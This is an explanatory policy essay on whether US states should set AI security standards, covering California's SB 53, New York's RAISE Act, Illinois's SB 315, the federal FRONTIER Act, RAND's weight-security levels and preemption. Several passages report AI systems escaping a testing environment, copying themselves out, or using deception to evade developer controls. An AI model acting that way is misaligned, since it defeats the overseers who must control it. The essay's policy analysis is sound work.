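# Whether State and Local Governments Should Set Security Standards for Artificial Intelligence

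## What is an AI security standard, and which governments could set one?

An AI security standard is a rule that requires companies to prevent the theft of an advanced AI model, stop users from causing mass harm with it, or keep the model itself under control. The first binding rules of this kind in the United States came from California, whose governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own. Federal officials have pushed back. When Utah's legislature took up a similar bill in February 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*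 (2026). Much of the industry also wants a single national rule, though developers are split. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly lists the AI developer Anthropic among the bill's supporters and several technology trade groups among its critics. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, though he also said he would reintroduce his bill, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

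The rules in dispute apply to only a handful of companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took a very large amount of computing power to train. Most of these laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A deployer, such as a retailer that answers customers with a chatbot, puts the model to use. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, considered SB 53 novel because it puts duties on developers rather than deployers.

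### Theft, misuse and loss of control

People mean at least three different things by the security of an AI model. The most familiar is protection from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) explained what a thief would gain. Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model avoids paying for the data, research and computing needed to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's basic design, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The developer then can't refuse the thief's requests or notice patterns in them. If a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, guarding its own copies achieves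 nothing.

A paying customer can misuse a model without breaking in, by asking it for help with a pathogen or with an attack on a power grid. Developers defend against this differently than they do against break-ins, by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests, or holding a capability back.

Loss of control concerns what the model itself does. In July 2026, when House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier models, Representative Erin Houchin said an advanced system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, "reaching systems it was never supposed to touch". Her statement appears in a press release from the office of Representative Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill.

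California's definition of catastrophic risk directly covers the last two dangers. *California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, applies the term to a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The act deals with theft of a model's weights separately, by requiring developers to address it in their safety plans.

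These aims only partly overlap. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, treat a model that tries to copy itself out of a company's systems as a kind of insider threat, and they note that the defenses against it are largely the ones that would stop a foreign intelligence service. A thief can also run a stolen model without the developer's controls on misuse. But securing the weights does not stop a customer from using the model to work on a pathogen. Because the aims differ, a law's wording matters. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model and the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. Judging by the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the definition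 in the FRONTIER Act has no such condition.

As that phrase "critical safety incident" suggests, lawmakers do not keep security and safety separate. In technical usage, safety is the broader term and includes accidents, while security assumes an adversary. Loss of control blurs this distinction because the adversary, if there is one, may be the model. The choice of word probably has some influence on disputes over jurisdiction, since people associate "security" with national defense and "safety" with building codes and restaurant inspections. In California, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while the FRONTIER Act would send much the same reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A rule with any of the three aims is a security standard, whatever its title.

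### From a published plan to an order to stop

The weakest instrument is a duty to publish a plan. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk and how they secure unreleased weights. The legislature chose the topics but left the content to the company, so a weak framework is lawful if the company follows it. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only the state attorney general can bring.

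Incident reporting rules require a little more of developers. A developer covered by SB 53 must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials learn things from these reports that they could not learn from a plan, but only after the incident has happened.

Outside audits differ in what the auditor has to judge. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is far harder to judge than whether the company did what it promised, and auditors have no settled method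 for doing so.

A required level of protection means that the government itself specifies how secure a developer must be. SB 53 does not do this. The FRONTIER Act would partly do so, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks by rule.

An approval requirement bars a developer from releasing a model until an official agrees. The United States has no such requirement for frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new models.

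The last and most drastic power is to order a developer to stop. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding, and a developer who defied an order would owe up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer might well prefer this power to a licensing system, since every new model would need a license but most companies would never receive an order to stop.

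Two other tools fall outside this ladder. Liability lets injured people sue, which gives developers a reason to take care without officials telling them how. It is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. Purchasing conditions are contract terms under which a government buys only from vendors that meet its security requirements. They bind only vendors that want the government's business, but a government can adopt them without regulating anyone else.

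### What a required level of protection would contain

RAND's 2024 study is still the usual reference for how such a requirement might be written. RAND interviewed 32 experts, cataloged 38 ways to steal model weights, and proposed five security levels. Each level is defined by the attacker it should defeat and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of the measures in RAND's benchmark |
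|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, a log of who had access |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
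| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

A statute using this scheme could either name the attackers ("cybercrime syndicates and insiders") and let the developer choose how to stop them, or list the required measures. RAND saw a risk in both approaches, since a company can follow a loose framework and remain insecure, while a rigid one can distract it from its own weak points. The researchers also insisted, with reason, that their benchmarks were not a compliance regime. Their experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible."

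The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centers and government, issued a preliminary draft standard for the top level in March 2026 and hopes to make that level attainable by 2028 or 2029. The draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights are kept inside it in "enclaves", each confined to a single building. A physical limit on how much data can cross an enclave's boundary applies even if every other defense fails. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Staff are vetted in five tiers, and only those in the highest may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted. Some of these measures would change how companies work. For example, training one model across several distant data centers might become impractical.

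Protecting a model's weights may not be enough either, because an employee can give away the techniques behind the model in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to these techniques. The higher levels involve restrictions on travel, remote work and ordinary research habits that a legislature would hesitate to impose on a private firm.

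A state could put the measures in SL1 through SL3 into a statute now, because none of them depends on secret knowledge. It would still be borrowing from federal texts. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a security publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency; SL4 includes the strictest federal rules for cloud services; and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. At the highest levels, a state could require security that it has no means of helping a company achieve. RAND expected SL5 to need help from the national security community, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting of employees can ever be good enough without the government. This is a strong argument for federal involvement at the highest levels, but not obviously an argument against a state rule at the lower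 ones.

### Federal, state and local power

Federal, state and local governments could all use these instruments, but their legal powers differ. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The main one in this field is the power over interstate commerce, which is why the FRONTIER Act covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". States have a general power to legislate for the health and safety of their people, within limits that the Constitution and federal law set. Cities and counties are political subdivisions of a state and have the power that the state gives them, which it can usually take back.

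Preemption determines whose rule applies when two governments regulate the same thing. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, in which a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, in which courts infer displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. States can also preempt local rules. SB 53 displaces any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025, that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

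Congress can preempt state law to different degrees. Suppose it required developers to report stolen model weights within 72 hours. If that rule were a floor, a state could keep a 24-hour deadline, but a state law allowing 15 days would be preempted. If it were a ceiling, states could not require more, so the 24-hour deadline would be preempted too. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is close to a ceiling for the subjects it covers, because it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting.

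A savings clause lists what a federal statute does not override. The one in the FRONTIER Act spares, among other things, laws that protect minors and states' rules for their own purchasing. Duke University (2022) defines floor preemption as an express preemption clause joined to a savings clause for stricter state laws, so a few words in a savings clause can change which state laws survive. On November 19, 2026, Representative Trahan published a revised outline of her bill that would turn its bar on state obligations into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress has enacted neither version. In the year before the outline, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

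## How do security standards differ from consumer and civil-rights rules?

Many state AI laws govern how companies treat customers, tenants and job applicants, rather than security risks such as stolen models or engineered pathogens. An argument for federal control of security does not automatically extend to these laws. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026), most of the prominent state laws cover either the few developers of frontier models or particular uses of generative AI, such as companion chatbots and deepfakes. Colorado's law on automated decisions, the clearest example of a civil-rights rule for AI, fits neither category because it applies to ordinary businesses in many industries.

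### Colorado's civil-rights rule

Governor Jared Polis signed the original act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), on May 17, 2024. It applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about Colorado residents, such as whether to hire someone or approve a loan. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected trait such as race, age or disability. Most deployers also had to run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact at least once a year. A company that discovered its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

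None of this took effect. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the risk-management programs, annual assessments and 90-day reports, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

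The remaining requirements are mostly procedural. For example, an employer that uses software to rank applicants must give notice that it does so. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to send a plain-language explanation of the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask how to correct false data and, where "commercially reasonable", have a trained person with the power to overrule the software review the case. The software's developer must tell the employer what the product is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and what its limitations are.

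The attorney general alone enforces these duties, and usually has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. In late October 2026, a court order in a pending lawsuit barred the office from starting enforcement. Colorado dropped its requirement that companies look for discrimination in advance, but its older laws against discrimination still apply. An applicant who sues under them can hold the employer and the developer each liable for its share of the fault, although the developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or otherwise provided for.

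### Three cases and six differences

Three examples illustrate the difference: an employer's screening software ranks older applicants lower, a chatbot tells a 14-year-old it is a licensed therapist and keeps chatting when he mentions suicide, and a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights.

| | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot that harms a minor | Stolen model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
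| Who suffers, and where? | Applicants for particular jobs | A child and the family, at home | The developer at first, then possibly people anywhere |
| Is there a hostile adversary? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Does the rule act before or after harm? | Either can work | Mostly before | It has to act before |
| What does the regulator need to know? | Hiring records, rejection rates by group | Chat logs, the company's tests and protocols | The company's defenses and the attackers' methods, some of them classified |
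| Can the company show compliance in public? | Largely | Largely | Only in outline |
| Can damages repair the harm? | Mostly | Sometimes, but not a death | Hardly ever |

Colorado's 2026 act ties its hiring rule to a place by protecting job applicants who live in the state and anyone a business evaluates for an opportunity there. A child who uses a chatbot can be tied to a state just as easily, wherever the company has its offices. But a thief who copies a model's weights from a server in one state may use them against people in another state or country, so the legislature with authority over the server may represent few of the eventual victims.

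An employer rarely gains anything from a biased tool, so a regulator can point out the problem and expect the employer to fix it. Colorado's 60-day grace period depends on that expectation. The state's Department of Law has also said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, criticizes that promise as undefined and not binding. An intelligence service, by contrast, looks for whatever the rule overlooked, so a developer can satisfy every item on a state's list and still have its model weights stolen by a route that nobody listed. Chatbot rules have a milder version of this problem because teenagers lie about their age.

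Consumer law can act before harm as well as after it, as Colorado's history shows. The state's 2024 act was preventive, but the legislature later chose to rely more on explanations and appeals. It could do so because an employer can reconsider a wrongful rejection. The same legislature chose prevention for chatbots. Its new chatbot law requires age estimation, protections for minors and protocols for users in crisis, and forbids a chatbot to present its output as equivalent to a licensed professional's, according to National Law Review's *The Statute Was the Threat. The Rule is the Invoice* (2026). For the theft of model weights, a legislature has no real choice but to rely on prevention. A prompt report of a theft can help officials warn others, but no court order will retrieve every copy.

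Regulators' need for information probably matters most to the dispute over jurisdiction. An official who suspects a hiring tool of bias can compare rejection rates by age and ask for the records that Colorado requires employers to keep for three years. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to enforce the 2026 act in its first fiscal year, half of which falls before the act takes effect, and assumed that the department would need four-tenths of an additional employee. A regulator could not judge a frontier developer's defenses on that budget. It would need security engineers and, to judge defenses against the most capable attackers, intelligence about their methods, which state officials generally cannot see. The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity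 to understand frontier models' capabilities, partly by consulting the models' developers. However, classified intelligence matters much less at RAND's first three security levels.

A hiring notice is meant to be public, and a rejected applicant knows whether an explanation arrived, but a developer that published a full account of how it guards its model weights would help thieves. Both Colorado acts allow for this. The 2024 act did not require developers to disclose anything that would create a security risk to them. The 2026 act does not require companies to reveal model weights to the people who review decisions, or to give consumers information that would compromise legally required cybersecurity programs. The public therefore has to trust someone who has seen the details of a developer's security. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies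 signed on September 29, 2026, calls for independent external evaluation, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026). An independent evaluator could report that a developer's defenses are adequate without publishing how they work.

Money can make up for most of what a rejected applicant loses, and a court can sometimes order the employer to offer the job, but neither remedy can bring back a dead child. In this respect, the chatbot case is closer to the theft of model weights than to the hiring case. A theft of weights may not injure anyone for months, and if it then contributes to a disaster, the victims may never learn that a stolen model was involved.

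### The line between development and use

Many proposals sort AI rules by whether they govern how companies build a model or how people use it. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) was an early statement of this idea. Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a stake in the answer. He argued that governments have traditionally punished what people do with a technology and left its design alone. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not prescribe how to make hammers. Lawmakers likewise left the internet's basic protocols unregulated, while applications and users remained subject to the law. In Perault's view, rules on development burden startups more than large companies and do not change whether a criminal is liable for using AI to commit fraud.

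a16z has also used the distinction between AI use and development to divide authority between state and federal governments. Its *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* accepts that states have an important role in governing the use of AI but warns that a patchwork of state laws on development would hinder a national strategy. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* argues that the Constitution gives Congress authority over the national market, so states that set rules for building models risk exceeding their own authority.

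Federal proposals have since adopted the distinction. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models for three years. It would have exempted general laws, as well as rules on deployment and use, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). Government Technology reported that the White House framework would also preempt state laws that regulate AI development.

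The line between training a model and using it gives sensible answers for frontier model training and for hiring tools. A company trains a model once for the whole country, while an employer in Denver uses it on job applicants there.

Much security work happens after release. For example, a developer can watch for suspicious requests only while people are using the product. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the June draft would have left in place state rules on the "implementation, deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of AI systems. Read literally, that wording would have let a state require frontier developers to monitor their customers, but perhaps not to protect the weights of a model still in training.

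Civil-rights rules can also regulate how AI is developed, because bias often enters a system during training. Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers to document how they examined their training data for possible bias. Its milder replacement still requires them to describe the categories of data they used. A ban on state regulation of "development" could therefore apply to a rule about hiring, depending on how a court interpreted the word.

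Theft hardly fits the distinction, because a thief may copy the weights during training or a year after release, and the locks and access controls are much the same in both cases. When a safeguard falls on both sides of the distinction, the outcome may depend on who gets the benefit of the doubt. The Washington Legal Foundation noted that Anthropic has argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority".

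The hammer analogy is also weaker for security than for consumer protection. Perault's examples include fraud, civil-rights violations and the sharing of intimate images without consent. In each case, a court can at least in principle punish the person responsible, and the threat of punishment deters others. But a county prosecutor can do little to punish or deter a foreign intelligence service. One misuse of a stolen frontier model might also injure far more people than anyone could with a hammer, which strengthens the case for rules that apply before harm occurs.

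### Four hard cases

Suppose a scammer abroad uses an AI model to imitate the voice of a woman's grandson and persuades her to wire him $9,000. There is an adversary, as in a security case, but the case belongs with consumer protection because the victim is local, money would fully compensate her, and a prosecutor can prove the fraud without classified information. It is also clearly about how the model was used. But the state may never find the scammer, and it might then want to penalize the company whose model produced the voice. The White House framework would prevent states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, according to Government Technology. The state would then have authority over the use of AI but no one it could penalize for the fraud.

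A chatbot that helps a man plan a shooting at a mall is harder to classify. Refusals and monitoring might have stopped him, and the same safeguards protect against a customer who wants help with a pathogen. But the victims are local, and investigators need chat logs more than secrets. The case might not even count as a catastrophic risk. California's definition covers advice only on weapons of mass destruction, so it would probably exclude a chatbot that advised a gunman, even if more than 50 people died. A federal law that used the same definition to set its scope would leave the shooting to the states, although preventing it might depend on the same software as preventing the cases the law took away from them.

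A negligence suit over weak security rests on the general duty to take reasonable care, which applies to a trucking company as much as to an AI developer. The June draft would have left such suits alone because it preserved common-law remedies. But a verdict could in effect set a security standard under state law. If someone stole a model from an employee's laptop and used it to shut down a hospital's computers, a jury might find that the developer should never have allowed the weights onto laptops, and other developers would learn from the verdict what they had to do. This would not happen often, because the hospital would have to prove that the attacker used the stolen copy, and the best evidence might be held by an intelligence agency that would not release it.

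Data-breach laws show the difference in purpose. Every state requires companies, including AI companies, to notify residents when someone steals certain kinds of personal information. An AI company must send notices if a thief takes customers' names and Social Security numbers, but it usually has no duty under these laws if the thief takes only the weights of its best model, because weights are not ordinarily personal information. The theft of the weights could do far more damage, but these laws exist to protect the individuals whose data a company holds.

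### Dividing authority by subject

Another approach is to divide authority by type of danger. In The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, David Beier, formerly Vice President Al Gore's chief domestic policy adviser, proposes giving the federal government the predominant role in national security, defense and cybersecurity. That role would cover the prevention of biological and chemical weapons, the security of infrastructure such as the power grid, and transnational crimes such as bank fraud. States would keep their authority over local health and safety, the electricity and water that data centers consume, and lawsuits for fraud, negligence and other traditional wrongs.

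This handles stolen weights better than the line between development and use does, because a theft is a cybersecurity matter whenever it happens. It still leaves overlaps. Fraud is on both lists, so the call from the supposed grandson could be a federal matter as a transnational crime and a state matter as a lawsuit. Beier defends state lawsuits, arguing that they provide remedies without imposing conflicting technical standards. That is true of most, but the verdict about laptops would come close to a technical standard, and a jury in another state might demand something different.

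Beier's proposal also does not support removing state security laws now. He calls California's SB 53 a good start that should remain in place until Congress passes a similar federal law, and he considers voluntary standards insufficient. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly observed that when Congress preempts state law, it typically puts a federal rule in its place, and that writing the rule often helps clarify which state powers it should displace.

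LawAI, a legal research institute, argues against dividing authority between Congress and the states in advance. It holds that Congress should preempt fairly narrow categories of state law over several years, in response to the laws states actually pass, and that the United States has never settled authority over an important new technology in any other way. The hard cases lend this some support, since a statute written around either "development" or "cybersecurity" would have surprising results in several of them. But waiting is riskier for security standards than for consumer and civil-rights rules, because a security gap may be discovered only after someone has exploited it, whereas Congress can correct a clumsy hiring law after a few years of experience.

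### What attorneys general already do

State attorneys general already enforce security duties through consumer law, which is the most serious difficulty for anyone who wants to make security federal. In 2017, hackers took the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, which had failed to patch a known flaw in its software. Two years later, the attorneys general of 48 states joined a settlement that required the company to improve its security as well as pay. Federal prosecutors then charged four members of China's military with the theft. The states did not need to identify the attackers or see intelligence about them, because they could show that the company had failed to fix a known flaw.

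Nothing obvious stops a state from treating model weights the same way. Colorado's 2026 act treats violations of its rules on automated decisions as deceptive trade practices, and a legislature could just as easily amend its consumer protection statute to require developers to secure weights. Even without a new law, an attorney general might sue a developer that falsely told customers it kept its weights on an isolated network.

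Those who favor federal control can reply that the Equifax case depended on the states acting for millions of identifiable people who had lost their data, and that a theft of model weights would have no such victims. A suit for deception also works only against a company that has made a promise, so the developer that says least about its security runs the least risk of such a suit. And a duty of "reasonable" security takes much of its meaning from what competent companies ordinarily do. That standard was enough to fault a company for leaving a server unpatched, but it is a poor guide to stopping a top-priority operation by a major state, where even RAND's experts disagreed about what would work.

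The reply is persuasive for the highest levels of protection but weak for the lower ones. If a developer let staff reach its model weights with only a password, an attorney general could prove the failure with the company's own records and an ordinary expert witness. It would be harder to prove that a developer needed eight independent layers of defense rather than four, and the best witnesses might not be allowed to testify.

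## What have the states required so far?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier developers to publish a security plan and follow it, but none sets a level of protection the plan must reach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Governor Gavin Newsom described California's SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it. The other two laws follow it closely, often word for word. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly outside audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) called a significant step beyond the other two laws.

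The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same definitions. Each law applies to every company that trains a frontier model, but only "large frontier developers" must write a security plan. SB 53 defines these as developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents.

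| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a plan | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Security duty | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | Same, but described "in detail" | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
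| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration | Attorney general; the emergency agency for registration |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
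| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plans and audits January 1, 2028 |

SB 53 names no start date, so it took effect under California's usual rule, on the January 1 after its signing.

### The duty to secure model weights

All three laws require the plan to cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether the threat comes from inside or outside the company. In California and Illinois, the developer must describe how it "approaches" these practices, and in New York it must describe in detail how it "handles" them. No other provision in the three laws governs how a developer guards its weights.

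Suppose one developer's plan keeps the weights on isolated servers and requires two employees to approve any copy, while a competitor's plan relies on passwords and an access log. Both plans are lawful. If an engineer at each company then copies the weights to a laptop, the more careful company has broken its plan and may owe a penalty, but the competitor may have broken nothing. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise little. Developers also have some reason to promise more, because the plans are public and customers can compare them. New York also requires detail, which may make a vague plan harder to defend there.

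An attorney general who wanted to require more could argue from the definitions. All three laws define a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a plan that plainly mitigated nothing might not qualify. The California Legislature also directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally. This argument might defeat a sham plan, but it probably wouldn't persuade a court to impose anything as definite as RAND's third security level. Lawmakers in California and New York wrote that they intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. The statement about due care would make little sense if they thought the laws already required it.

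The plan must also describe the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer does not have to adopt any particular one, but if its plan says it will meet a named standard, that promise becomes enforceable. This is probably the most likely way for a specific level of protection to become legally binding under these laws, and the company would choose that level.

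A developer can also weaken its plan. It has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the weaker plan could be in force for weeks before outsiders learn of it. State officials have no power to reject the change. Developers may also redact anything that would endanger their cybersecurity or trade secrets, if they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. It is reasonable to redact the details of how a company guards its model weights, but an outsider would need those details to judge the plan.

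The word "unreleased" leaves some doubt about which weights the plan must cover. The weights of a model that customers use through a chatbot are unreleased in the sense that nobody outside the company can download them. But a developer might argue that they stop being unreleased once the model goes on sale, since the same laws require developers to publish the model's "release date". The broader reading, which includes models on sale, is better because a thief gains as much from copying a commercial model as from copying one still in testing. However, it appears that a court could easily adopt either reading.

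### Stricter duties that lawmakers gave up

California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to shut the model down completely and reasonable protections against unauthorized access, suited to the model's risks and to attackers as capable as state-backed hackers. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and required yearly outside audits from 2026.

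"Reasonable" is a loose standard, but it is still a required level of protection. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that a company's defenses were inadequate even if the company had followed its own plan, an argument that is largely unavailable under SB 53.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they would be used in high-risk settings. He argued that it would apply strict standards to the basic functions of large models but miss smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public a false sense of security. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating the technology's implications for national security, and said a California-only approach might be warranted if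 Congress failed to act, as long as it was based on evidence.

Part of Newsom's objection to the vetoed bill also applies to SB 53, the law he signed. SB 53 kept the bill's computing threshold, although the legislature conceded in its findings that smaller models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. SB 53 made a larger change to the developer's duty, replacing the state's test of reasonable protection with the developer's own plan.

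New York also scaled back its requirements. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had a broader list of reportable incidents, which included the theft, unauthorized access or escape of model weights, according to National Law Review. A theft could qualify if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's approach.

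### Reports of incidents and internal risks

In all three states, a critical safety incident now means theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, or a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception is the only kind of incident that a developer might have to report before anyone is harmed.

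New York and Illinois have copied the gap in California's SB 53 that leaves most thefts unreported. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights in March and the developer discovers the theft in April. In June, the attackers use the model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer learns in August that the stolen model was used. Only then, five months after the theft, would it have to report within 72 hours in New York or Illinois, or 15 days in California. The shorter deadlines would move the report up by only 12 days.

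The 24-hour rule leaves the same gap because it also applies only to critical safety incidents. Read literally, it would not cover a developer that knew a thief was about to use its model in an attack. It also would not cover a model that broke out of its test environment and reached other companies' systems, unless the episode involved the specified kind of deception or caused injury or one of the catastrophic harms.

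SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include a theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property. That definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents. They can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's amended act has none.

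Officials may get earlier warning from another duty. Large developers must give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they use internally. The summaries are due every three months by default. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but one in New York or Illinois needs the state agency's agreement. Developers must send the summaries even if no one has been hurt, and the summaries cover models that the public has never seen. But the developer makes the assessment and writes the summary, so officials have little to check a reassuring one against.

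### Audits and outside verifiers

Illinois has gone furthest in checking what developers claim. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to the unredacted plan and any other materials reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking, which should let the auditor examine the defenses around model weights without creating another place from which the details could be stolen.

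The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Since one of those duties is to follow the security plan, the auditor would have to compare the plan with what employees actually do. This makes the plan's promises more credible, but the developer still chooses what to promise. An auditor who found weights on a laptop at the more careful company would report a deviation, but could report full compliance after finding the same thing at the competitor that had promised only passwords and a log.

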